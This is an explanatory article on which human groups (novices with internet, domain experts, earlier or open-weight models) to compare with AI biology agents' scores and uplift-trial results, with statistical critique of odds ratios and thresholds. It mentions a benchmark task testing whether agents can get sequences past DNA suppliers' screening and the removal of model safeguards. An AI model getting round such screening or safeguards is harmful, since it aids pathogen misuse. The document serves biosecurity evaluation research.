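# Human comparison groups for interpreting the scores of AI biology agents

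## What a biology agent's score is compared with

Companies that build large language models, and outside organisations that test them, measure how well the models do biology. They want to know how much a model could speed up research and whether it could help someone cause harm with a pathogen or toxin. For years most of these tests consisted of written questions. Many are now practical tasks, such as designing DNA fragments, running protein-design software or programming a laboratory robot. An agent is a language model that works through this kind of task in many steps, using tools such as code, search and biology software.

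A biology agent receives a score, often between 0 and 1. To judge risk from that score, a reader has to know how people do on the same task, and researchers disagree about which people to compare the agent with. The choice matters because the same score can look alarming or unremarkable depending on the comparison group.

### What the agent has to do

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) has a typical set-up. It is a suite of three tasks from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Anthropic and OpenAI both cite its tasks in the reports they publish with new models. The agent works entirely on a computer, with written instructions and tools: a command line, a programming environment and, for some tasks, web search or a simulator. When it submits an answer, a program checks the answer against criteria fixed in advance, and each criterion met earns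 part of the credit. In one task, the agent designs DNA fragments that a commercial supplier could make and a laboratory could rejoin. In another, it writes a program for a robot to carry out a standard DNA assembly. The third tests whether the agent can get a sequence past the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is a recent example of a developer using the suite, with four automatic checks on the fragment task.

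*Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation* (2026) recommends tasks with biological data, software dependencies and intermediate files that a grader can inspect. It also recommends withholding full credit for a correct answer if the agent skipped the required tools or made up evidence.

*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) splits a protein-design workflow into one planning task and eight execution tasks, and runs each agent ten times on each task. It reports a mean score, which includes partial credit, and a success rate, which counts only perfect answers. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.86 on the step where the agent runs the design software, but got it completely right in only four of ten runs. The paper estimates success on the whole workflow by multiplying the success rates of the eight execution steps. For Gemini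 3 Pro, the only model that got every step right at least once, the product is about 0.027, although its mean score was above 0.9 on five of the eight steps. This estimate is rough because it treats the steps as independent, and because the agents received correct results from earlier steps when a later step needed them.

### Why a score of 0.6 means little alone

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, that if a model scores 60% on a benchmark, nobody can tell the real-world risk from that score alone. How such a score compares with human performance depends on the task. On the robot task in SecureBio's ABC-Bench, 0.6 would be three times the mean of 0.20 for the PhD-level biologists who tried it, but on the design-software step in SecureBio's ABLE, it would be well below the experts' mean of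 0.86.

Scores also depend on how a study treats refusals, in which a model declines a task on safety grounds. Some studies score a refusal as zero, and others leave it out. Liu and colleagues leave refusals out, so Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect 1.00 on the fragment task although it refused more than half of the attempts. If refusals counted as zeros, it would score less than 0.5. The higher figure is closer to what the model can do, while the lower one is closer to what an ordinary user would have got out of it.

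Even if an agent scores higher than every expert, its score doesn't measure what a person could already do with a search engine and free software. A model adds risk only if it makes something possible, or easier, for someone who could not have done it as well without the model.

### The agent against people, or people with AI against people without

Two different experiments put people next to an agent's score, and writers on the subject often run them together.

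In one kind of comparison, the agent works alone and people do the same task without it. This measures how capable the agent is. The human baseline consists of the scores of a defined group of people under stated conditions, and the people researchers recruit to produce it are called baseliners. ABC-Bench and ABLE both compare unaided agents with experts who may not use AI.

In the other experiment, researchers compare people who are given access to AI with comparable people who are not, rather than comparing the agent itself with people. The people without AI are the control group, and they usually have ordinary internet search. Uplift is how much better the group with AI does. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial in a physical laboratory, randomly assigning 153 novices to the internet alone or to the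 internet plus AI.

An AI model that scores well alone does not necessarily help novices score well. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of score. On a test of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 0.492 and experts without AI scored 0.325. Novices who could consult such models scored 0.253, which is below the experts and about half the models' own score, even though the novices had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had 15 to 30. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to poor elicitation (elicitation is the effort made to get the best performance from a model or a person). On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices with AI did better than the best model alone, scoring 0.278 compared with 0.211.

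The word "uplift" causes some of the confusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists how leading organisations use it. RAND, an American research institute, uses it for any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Security Institute ties it to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it means the improvement from one model version to the next, which involves no human participants. The same guidelines note that many capability thresholds, the levels at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards, do not specify whether the human in the comparison has access to AI. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), defines capability uplift as an ability of AI systems to do research faster and with less need for expertise, and discusses both trials with novices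 and agents outperforming experts under that heading.

Cai and colleagues come close to making the same mistake. They conclude from the scores of agents working alone that current models can substantially lower the barriers to protein design. They leave to future work the trial that would measure this, which would compare people with and without AI on the same tasks.

### Which people, and under what conditions

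Novices have little or no training in the biology tested, and domain experts have a doctorate or equivalent experience in the field. Students and trained non-specialists, such as biologists from another branch, fall between the two. Each of these three groups can work with or without AI, which gives six possible human groups in addition to the agent working alone. Studies define the groups differently. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study included graduates in English and film, while half of those in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial came from biological subjects.

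In a measurement of uplift, the two groups' conditions should differ only in access to AI. Hong and colleagues gave both arms 39 four-hour sessions, an equipped laboratory, laptops, and a list of materials from which participants had to pick the right ones. They blocked language models on the internet arm's laptops and network. Even so, 4 of that arm's 76 members admitted to occasionally using AI. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

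An agent and a person can never work under identical conditions. The agent needs no pay and does not tire, and it may have a programming environment where a biologist would use a purpose-built design tool. Researchers therefore have to decide what to hold equal. A comparison is time-matched when both sides have the same amount of time, and cost-matched when both spend the same amount of money. Researchers should state whether time means clock time or working hours, and what the cost includes. Liu and colleagues gave their baseliners at most five hours and paid them $200 for each finished task, provided they made a reasonable effort. The baseliners in ABLE had between one and four hours, depending on the task.

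McCaslin and colleagues want every report with a human baseline to state the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how much time they had and how much they used, their tools, and their incentives to try hard. They worry that a poorly motivated group will produce a low baseline, making the model look more dangerous than it is. Practice falls short of these recommendations. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines against a checklist and found shortcomings in how researchers conduct and document them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) assessed three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM criteria and found noticeable differences.

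### The summary measures

Researchers must choose how to express the gap between two groups' scores. In the table, *a* and *b* are the groups' success rates, written as fractions.

| Measure | Formula | Value if both sides do equally well |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | a − b | 0 |
| Ratio of success rates | a / b | 1 |
| Odds ratio | [a / (1 − a)] / [b / (1 − b)] | 1 |
| Percentile among baseliners | 100 × (baseliners who score below the agent) / (all baseliners) | about 50 |
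| Normalised score | (model − expert) / (1 − expert) | 0 |

When success is rare, the ratio between two success rates can be large even though the difference is small. A rise from 1% to 3% and a rise from 10% to 30% are both a ratio of 3, but the first adds two successes per hundred attempts and the second adds twenty.

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Odds ratios are common because the standard statistical models for yes-or-no results produce them, and they always lie further from 1 than the ratio of the success rates does. The two ratios are close when success is rare, but not when it is common. In the cell-culture task of Hong and colleagues, 68.8% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, which gives a ratio of 1.25 and an odds ratio of about 1.8.

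Zhang and colleagues evidently describe an odds ratio as a plain ratio of accuracies. They write that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than the control group, but they label the interval around that number an odds-ratio interval. Their adjusted accuracies were about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, a ratio of about 3.4. The effect is large on either measure, but the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* has already repeated the higher figure as a statement about accuracy.

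A percentile ranks an agent's score among the scores of people who did the same task, and it is coarse when there are few people. Liu and colleagues had twelve experts on the fragment task, so each expert accounts for about eight percentile points. Two models that scored 0.75 and 0.76 were at the 58th and 92nd percentiles because several experts scored between them.

The normalised score is the agent's lead over the experts divided by the difference between a perfect score and the experts' score. It is 0 when the agent equals the experts, 1 when the agent is perfect, and negative when the agent does worse than the experts. It magnifies small gaps when experts score near the maximum. On the ABLE step where experts averaged 0.86, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.76, and this gap of 0.10 gives a normalised score of about −0.7.

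*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tried out a laboratory protocol on volunteers, concluded that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do instead of formally testing whether uplift occurred. That may suit a small pilot, but a developer deciding whether to release a model will still want some estimate of how large the uplift is.

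### An invented example

In this invented example, novices with the internet succeed at a multi-step biology task 10% of the time, novices with AI 30%, students without AI 35%, experts without AI 50%, and the agent alone 60%.

| Pair | Difference in points | Ratio | Odds ratio | What the pair supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with AI / novices with internet | +20 | 3.0 | 3.9 | AI access tripled the novices' success rate: uplift |
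| Novices with AI / students | −5 | 0.86 | 0.80 | With AI, novices come close to students who have none |
| Novices with AI / experts | −20 | 0.60 | 0.43 | AI did not bring novices up to expert level |
| Agent alone / novices with internet | +50 | 6.0 | 13.5 | The agent outscores unaided novices |
| Agent alone / students | +25 | 1.7 | 2.8 | The agent outscores students |
| Agent alone / experts | +10 | 1.2 | 1.5 | The agent outscores experts |
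| Agent alone / novices with AI | +30 | 2.0 | 3.5 | Novices got less out of AI than an agent achieves by itself |

The odds ratio in the top row is 0.30/0.70 (0.429) divided by 0.10/0.90 (0.111), or about 3.9. Reporting that AI made novices "3.9 times as successful" would overstate the effect, because their success rate tripled, from 10% to 30%. The agent's normalised score is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.2. The experts' average of 50% isn't enough to calculate the agent's percentile among them, because that average could come from experts who all do about equally well or from a few excellent ones among many who fail.

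These five numbers support three headlines: AI triples what novices can do, novices with AI still trail students, and AI beats experts. They do not show that a novice with this agent would succeed 60% of the time, or that the agent would help an expert, because no expert in the example had AI. The rates without AI are still useful as a scale. Experts are 40 points ahead of novices who have only the internet, and giving novices AI closed half of that gap.

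Group size also matters. With twenty novices in each group, rates of 10% and 30% amount to two people and six, and chance could well produce that difference.

### Three views on the right comparison

Researchers who accept these calculations still disagree about which comparison group should carry the most weight. Some focus on what AI adds for novices who already have the internet. Others compare the agent with domain experts, and a third group focuses on what AI adds for people with some training. One organisation may hold several of these views. Anthropic has run its own trials with novices, as Zhang and colleagues note, and it also cites ABC-Bench tasks, which have an expert baseline. SecureBio's researchers recruited those experts, and several SecureBio researchers also co-authored the novice study.

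## The case for comparing with novices who have the internet

Knowledge that could help someone misuse biology was already searchable on the internet before language models existed. The argument is that the risk a model adds is therefore the difference between what people achieve with it and what they would have achieved with a search engine. Anthropic gave this reason for the control groups in its early trials, saying that researchers should measure how useful AI is by comparing it with "the most easily accessible alternative", which is the internet. OpenAI had chosen the same baseline in January 2024 for *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which examined how much a model added to existing resources such as the internet. Half of the study's 100 participants were biology experts with PhDs.

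The main argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber people with training in biology. Zhang and colleagues count specialised expertise among the most important historical barriers to biological weapons. If AI lowers that barrier, more people could attempt something dangerous. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some of its coming models to reach the high-risk level in its safety policy and was worried about "novice uplift".

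Suppose 100,000 untrained people attempt a task, and AI raises their success rate from 0.1% to 0.4%. That adds 300 successes. If 1,000 experts attempt it and AI raises their rate from 30% to 50%, that adds only 200. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many people of either kind would try, so the example doesn't show which group matters more in reality. The argument depends on the number of added successes, which is the number of people who try multiplied by the difference between their success rates with and without AI. Headlines usually report the ratio between the rates instead.

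Until recently the evidence came from very small trials. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* listed such a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. According to Zhang and colleagues, the gains in these trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

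### How Zhang and colleagues tested novices

Zhang and colleagues wanted more participants and more tasks, and to let people use several models together, as a real user could. They come from SecureBio, two universities and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. They recruited 57 novices, defined as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and divided them into two cohorts.

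Ten participants came from outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Over two months they answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with AI and working without it. Each person therefore served as their own comparison, which makes differences in ability matter less. But the order was fixed rather than random, and anything a participant learned from a model on one question could help on a later question answered without one.

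The other 47 had STEM backgrounds and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned them to a task and to one of the two conditions, and most did only one task.

| Benchmark | What it covers | Cohort | Tasks | People per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting in virology laboratories | Non-STEM | 60 | 2 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical problems in work with human pathogens | Non-STEM | 40 | 2 |
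| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Laboratory techniques and calculations | Non-STEM | 40 | 2 |
| LAB-Bench | Literature, figures, databases and DNA sequences | Non-STEM | 28 | 2 |
| World Class Biology | Research questions with up to five parts | Non-STEM | 20 | 2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions with short answers | Non-STEM | 18 | 1 |
| ABC-Bench | DNA fragments, robot programming, supplier checks | STEM | 3 | 15 |
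| Long-Form Virology | One long design task in six parts | STEM | 1 | 15 |

By these counts, the ten non-STEM participants wrote nearly 400 answers, or about 39 each. Because there were only ten of them, the results on six of the eight benchmarks depend heavily on who they were. The labels are also imprecise. Two of the ten had studied computing, and one participant mentioned past laboratory work in notes on a LAB-Bench question.

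Participants working with AI could use OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a range of other models. The researchers added Claude Opus 4 after it came out halfway through the study, but only 11% of participants used it. About a third of all messages went to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could also request one report an hour from Gemini Deep Research, which searches the internet and writes long reports. All of these models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

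Participants in the control group, who worked without AI, could use ordinary search and any other source of information. Google now shows an AI-written summary, the AI Overview, above many search results, so the researchers told this group to use Google's "Web" tab, which omits the summary. The study's platform logged every call to a language model. The researchers could not rule out that someone used a chatbot elsewhere but thought it unlikely, because most people on the written tasks worked in person for an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers.

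That wage also gave people little reason to persist. A task ended when its time ran out, or when participants decided they had made no real progress since the last half-hourly checkpoint. The terms were the same for both groups, but novices reading specialist papers alone probably gave up sooner than those who could always get a suggestion from a chatbot. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore come from a difference in effort.

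### Scores with and without AI

Novices with AI did better than the control group on seven of the eight benchmarks. The table shows two of the written tests, the ABC-Bench task on DNA fragments, and the one benchmark without a gain.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | +0.226 | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | +0.309 | 4.0 |
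| ABC-Bench, DNA fragments | 0.167 | 0.778 | +0.611 | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | −0.048 | 0.9 |

On the two written tests in the table, novices with AI also scored higher than experts without it, who averaged 0.222 on the virology test and 0.310 on the pathogen test. AI made no difference on the ABC-Bench task about getting past suppliers' checks, where both groups scored zero.

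The long virology task was the longest and most involved in the study, but participants with AI did no better on it than those without. This differs from the general pattern in Scale AI's own summary of the results, which is that the largest gaps appeared on longer and more complex tasks. The researchers think this is because they gave every participant the main scientific paper on the subject, so people no longer had to find the right source, which is something AI does well. One participant without AI wrote that a language model seemed less necessary here because there was less information to look up.

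This explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it. Only about 15 people did the task, so a difference of 0.05 in either direction could easily be chance. The AI group did better on one part, worse on three and the same on another, and a mistake in the instructions for the last part makes the total harder to interpret. The researchers' analysis of participants' notes also fits the explanation poorly. It links AI access more to correcting major errors than to finding information, although the estimate of that effect is very uncertain, ranging from 6 to 67 percentage points.

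Novices in the study with programming skills and one well-chosen paper scored 0.58 without any AI. If the explanation is right, how much AI adds depends on how hard it is to find good sources without it, so a control group that has to find its own sources will make AI look more useful than one that starts with a reading list. Results like this are also why *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as its main label. The word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

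### Why "4.16 times more accurate" is an odds ratio

The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies, as the adjusted accuracies of about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it confirm.

An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219. Dividing these odds by one plus the odds converts them back to an accuracy of 0.219 / 1.219, or 18%. That is very close to the reported figure, and a control accuracy slightly below 5% would bring it closer still. If AI had made novices 4.16 times as accurate, their accuracy would have risen from 5% to about 21%.

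The ratio of the accuracies is only about 3.4. With the control group's accuracy held at 5%, the interval around the headline number, 2.63 to 6.87, corresponds to accuracies between 12% and 27% with AI, or a ratio between 2.4 and 5.3.

Both adjusted accuracies are lower than many of the raw scores. The paper's only description of the adjustment is that it accounts for variability. Statistical models that do this usually estimate the chance that a typical person answers a typical question correctly, and when most questions are very hard, that chance is lower than the plain average. The adjusted accuracy for novices with AI is 17%, but they probably got a larger share of the questions right.

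The misreading has spread because it is in the abstract. Zhang and colleagues repeat it in the version listed for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, gives the result as "roughly 4x more accurate". It also presents the study as a randomised trial, which is true of the 47 STEM participants but not of the ten who answered the written questions. A developer that compared 4.16 with a plain ratio from another trial would be comparing different measures.

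### When the control group scores near zero

The virology test has the highest ratio in the table of scores (5.4) but the smallest of the three gains in points, because its control group scored only 0.051.

That score is low partly by design. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* explains that the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test were meant to be impossible to look up. The scoring is also strict, because each question comes with a list of statements and an answer counts only if it picks out every correct one. Zhang and colleagues describe lists of four to ten statements, so a person who tossed a coin for each statement would be right about 6% of the time on the shortest lists and 0.1% of the time on the longest. Novices with a search engine therefore did about as well as they would have by guessing. The test is a poor measure of what the internet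 offers a novice, because its questions were designed to defeat search.

With 60 questions and two people on each, the control group probably gave about 60 answers, of which about three were right. Three more correct answers would have doubled its score and cut the ratio from 5.4 to about 2.8, but the difference would have fallen only from 23 points to about 18. Three correct answers in 60 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 14%, even if the answers are independent, which they are not with so few participants. If the AI group's score stays at 0.277, that range gives a ratio between 2 and 27 and a difference between 14 and 27 points.

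In the extreme case, the control group scores zero and the ratio is undefined. A single lucky success in that group would make the ratio very large.

The gain on the virology test may still be real. The researchers also counted how many changes it would take to turn each answer into the correct one, which gives credit for being nearly right. By that measure, the AI group was ahead at every checkpoint on all three tests with this format. But when the control group scores near zero, any precise claim about how many times better the AI group did is unreliable. For the argument about large numbers of novices, the difference in points is more stable and more relevant. Even so, a study of 57 people can't detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.4%, and a change that small could matter if enough people tried.

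### Models alone and novices with models

As on the molecular biology test, the best model alone outscored model-assisted novices on most of the benchmarks with scores for both. On LAB-Bench, the models alone scored 0.605 and the assisted novices scored 0.422. The average assisted novice would have scored higher by pasting each question into a good model and copying its answer.

Participants' notes suggest why. About 83% tried to check what a model told them, and about half were unsure which model to believe when the answers differed. Novices who check a correct answer will sometimes reject it because they don't understand the subject. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

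An uplift figure therefore estimates how much particular people gained from particular models, not the most that AI can do for novices. The same people could have gained more from the same models by trusting them more, and later models may offer more. Anthropic or OpenAI could not safely conclude from a modest result in one trial that a model will give only modest help once millions of people have had months to learn how to use it.

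Novices assisted by models can score higher than a model working alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, they beat the best model. On the pathogen test, they scored 0.413, almost the same as the models' average of 0.411. The novices could ask follow-up questions and compare several models, while each model working alone answered the written tests without examples or conversation.

The participants may also have been better at using AI than most novices. Some had experience testing or prompting language models. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, this is likely to be common because most such studies will recruit motivated college students who already know AI systems. It is unclear how much this experience matters. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices who reported more experience with language models did not clearly do better with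 AI than the others.

Novices with AI scored higher but were still overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the control group. Someone carrying out a long project with AI would therefore still act on many wrong answers with full confidence.

The claim that safeguards hardly got in the way is less well supported than the results on scores. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information. That figure is the share of AI users whose written notes contained no complaint about safeguards, as counted by a language model. After each task, the researchers questioned participants but did not ask directly about safeguards. The same analysis also records refusals by a language model for 22% of the control group, who should have had no model to refuse them, so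 its labels evidently contain errors. Most AI users probably got what they asked for, since their scores rose, but the study does not establish how often a model refused them.

### What "internet only" means now

The main objection to this approach is that a control group with internet access but no AI no longer resembles real novices. In 2022, a novice with the internet had a search engine, but a novice today also sees AI-written answers at the top of the search results, can use a capable chatbot for free, and can download other models. If the question is what a new model adds to what people can already do, a control group without AI is the wrong baseline, because the measured difference includes help that was already available from other AI tools.

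The control group is also hard to keep free of AI. McCaslin and colleagues point out that search engines increasingly include AI, that AI now writes much online text, and that participants in a long trial can use a chatbot at home. Switching off the AI Overview addresses only the first of these problems, so a novice who used the "Web" tab could still land on a page that a language model wrote.

Defenders of the comparison reasonably reply that contamination usually makes a trial underestimate what AI adds, because the two groups become more alike when some of the control group uses AI. This makes a large gain, like the one on the pathogen test, more convincing. A null result is still hard to interpret, because the trial may have compared people who use AI openly with people who use it without noticing.

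An internet-only control group is deliberately artificial. It shows how much AI as a whole has added since people had only search engines, which a government would want to know if it were deciding how much to spend on defences. Some developers specify a baseline year. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report published with the model), Anthropic measures uplift against tools available in 2023, "when AI models were much less capable". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline.

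Using the internet of a fixed year keeps the baseline constant. But researchers can only approximate the internet of 2023 by blocking parts of today's internet, and they have to block more each year.

### The previous model and open-weight models as controls

A developer about to release a model has the narrower question of what the release will add to what is already available. One way to answer it is to give the control group the previous model. Developers already compare new models with earlier ones in tests without human participants. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main model to compare with.

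Anthropic included an internet-only group in its Mythos Preview trial, although the participants were biologists with PhDs, not novices. They had to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure, and graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained. Six people had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 (the previous model), and twelve had Mythos Preview. Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview on its own five times.

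Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and, in an earlier trial, 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. The new model's advantage was 2.3 failures over its immediate predecessor but only 1.3 over the model before that. Results for the two older models may differ because the Opus 4.5 group had four days to fit in their work and the later groups had three. A comparison with "the previous model" therefore depends on which model that is and how its users happened to do. Anthropic describes the improvement over the internet-only group as significant, but says only that the new model's protocols were better on average than those written with Opus 4.6.

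A more basic weakness of using the previous model as a control is that small gains can add up unnoticed. Suppose each new model raises novices' success rate by five percentage points. After six releases the rate has risen by thirty points, but a developer that compared each model only with the one before could conclude every time that its release added little. An internet-only group in the same trial guards against this. Anthropic's design has one, though six people are too few to estimate the gap precisely.

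Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, raise a similar problem. Users can run them and retrain them to remove their safeguards, and their developers can't withdraw them. If such a model already helps novices as much as a new commercial model would, restricting the commercial one prevents little harm, and novices using the open-weight model are the fairest control group for judging that restriction. They are a bad control group for judging the overall danger from AI, because the comparison includes the open-weight model's help in the baseline.

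None of the trials described here gave a control group an open-weight model. Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have all released such models, and the Future of Life Institute listed no human uplift trial for any of them in July 2025. So when a developer argues that its model adds little to what people can already download, none of these trials measures how much the downloadable models help a novice.

| What the control group has | What the comparison measures | Where researchers have used it |
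|---|---|---|
| Internet with AI features blocked | What AI as a whole adds to search | Zhang and colleagues |
| An approximation of an earlier year's tools | What AI has added since that year | Anthropic (2023 tools) |
| The previous model | What the latest release adds | Anthropic's Mythos Preview trial |
| An open-weight model | What a restricted model adds to what anyone can download | None of the trials above |

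Whether a model can help people with little training now has less influence on Anthropic's release decisions. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September 2026, notes that the company treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known biological or chemical weapons. Another trial with such people could hardly raise that rating, so Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 focused on whether the model could replace expert researchers or speed up their work.

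## The case for comparing with domain experts

To find out whether a model could replace an expert, testers have to give it the tasks an expert does and compare its results with those of experts, because a trial with novices cannot show this.

Researchers who favour this comparison see expertise as the main barrier to the misuse of biology. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) explains that few people have cleared the high barriers to getting dangerous pathogens and learning the practical skills to work with them, which has kept the chance of misuse low. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai (2025), a co-author of both ABC-Bench and ABLE, described the danger from AI as "making this rare expertise commonplace".

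The case for comparing agents with experts is strongest when a user can hand the work over completely. Suppose that until now only a trained virologist could do one step of a project. If an agent does the step equally well, anyone who can operate the agent can get it done, whatever their training. The agent's ability then matters more than the user's, so the natural comparison is with the expert whom the user would otherwise have had to recruit. On this view, poor results in a trial with novices offer little reassurance, because novices using a model often do worse than the model does alone.

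Expert baselines are also practical because researchers can collect them once and compare every later model with them. A trial with novices can take months. In April 2026, SecureBio had about a week with two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was enough to compare their scores with those of experts.

Comparing an agent with experts can raise or lower concern about it. If an agent does much worse than experts at work that a dangerous project requires, its users probably still need an expert.

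### Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

Testers rule a danger in when they conclude from a high score that a model could help cause serious harm, and rule it out when they conclude from a low score that it could not. In principle, a low score supports a firmer conclusion than a high one, because a harmful project requires many steps and fails if any of them fails.

The chance of completing a whole project is at most the chance of completing its least likely necessary step. In ABLE, Gemini 3 Pro developed a completely correct design strategy in three of ten runs. Its chance of completing the whole workflow in a single attempt is therefore at most about 30%, even if it does everything else perfectly. This limit holds even when the steps depend on each other. Gemini 3 Pro was perfect on four other steps in every run, but those scores don't set a minimum, because they are compatible with any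 success rate on the whole workflow from 0% to 30%.

In practice, it is hard to rule out a danger from a low score. The score has to be the best the agent can do, and OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on capability because more prompting, longer runs or additional training could raise them. Users can also try again. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds in 30% of them has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, although somebody has to recognise which attempt worked. An agent that is worse than every expert could still greatly help a novice who would otherwise make no progress.

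If the recruited experts do worse than they would in their normal work, an agent can outscore them without being as good as a working expert. This makes it too easy to conclude that the agent poses a danger. But an agent that scores below even underperforming experts is clearly weak at the task, so it is safer to rule the danger out.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has an example of each conclusion. In OpenAI's safety policy, a model at the High level can give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. OpenAI checks for this by comparing the model with experts on four tests about laboratory problems. On three of the tests, the threshold is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. On the fourth, which tests unwritten know-how, the threshold is the score experts would get if their most common answer counted as their joint answer.

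| Test | Expert threshold | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten know-how and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds once OpenAI counted refusals as correct, and the company treats the model as High. It calls this a precaution and says laboratory trials could still change the conclusion. The High level concerns novices, but all four thresholds come from experts, so this part of the assessment depends on the argument that a model's expertise becomes available to anyone who uses it. Some thresholds are also based on few people. For example, OpenAI had 12 scientists for TroubleshootingBench, so the 80th percentile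 depends on the best two or three.

The level above, Critical, covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI ruled out this level for Astra because the model stayed below the threshold on all four tests in the current set, which include predicting the results of unpublished experiments. Astra's best score was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75 on one test, but 0.53 against 0.60 on another. OpenAI set the 0.75 threshold after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that the value was difficult to choose. That threshold therefore reflects what experts would find worrying, not a measured expert score.

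ProtocolQA is the one High-level test on which Astra fell short, but that result may depend on how the test was run. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) reports that the model scored 79.6% on an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, far above OpenAI's expert threshold of 54%. The two companies may have used different questions or graded the answers differently. Until someone tests both models in the same way, it is unclear whether current models are better or worse than experts at finding errors in published protocols.

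### From questions to tasks

The Virology Capabilities Test first drew wide attention to this comparison in April 2025. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed its 322 questions with 57 virologists. Thirty-six experts averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of virology. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, matched the median expert, and several stronger models outscored most of the experts.

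Scores have kept rising. In SecureBio's testing, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to outscore them all. OpenAI's next flagship reached about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. xAI reports 67.4% for Grok 4.6, about three times the experts' average, but doesn't state in its model card whether it used the same all-or-nothing scoring.

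xAI nevertheless concludes that Grok 4.6 offers "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor" and is below the company's safety thresholds. OpenAI counts a score above the experts' 80th percentile on the same test as a reason for precaution. An expert baseline settles little when two developers can look at scores well above it and reach opposite conclusions.

Models have also overtaken experts on most other question-and-answer tests in biology. Epoch AI found that models mostly scored below the expert baselines in early 2023 and have since clearly passed them, with scores on many tests approaching the maximum. SecureBio reports the same pattern on its public dashboard. A test that every leading model passes can no longer rule anything out, and OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four High-level tests for this reason. Question-and-answer tests also measure knowledge, but the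 argument about replacing experts is about what a model can do. Cai presented ABC-Bench and ABLE as tests of that ability.

### Agents and experts on ABC-Bench

Liu and colleagues published ABC-Bench in June 2026. They chose its three tasks because each corresponds to a step on a possible route to acquiring a hazardous DNA sequence.

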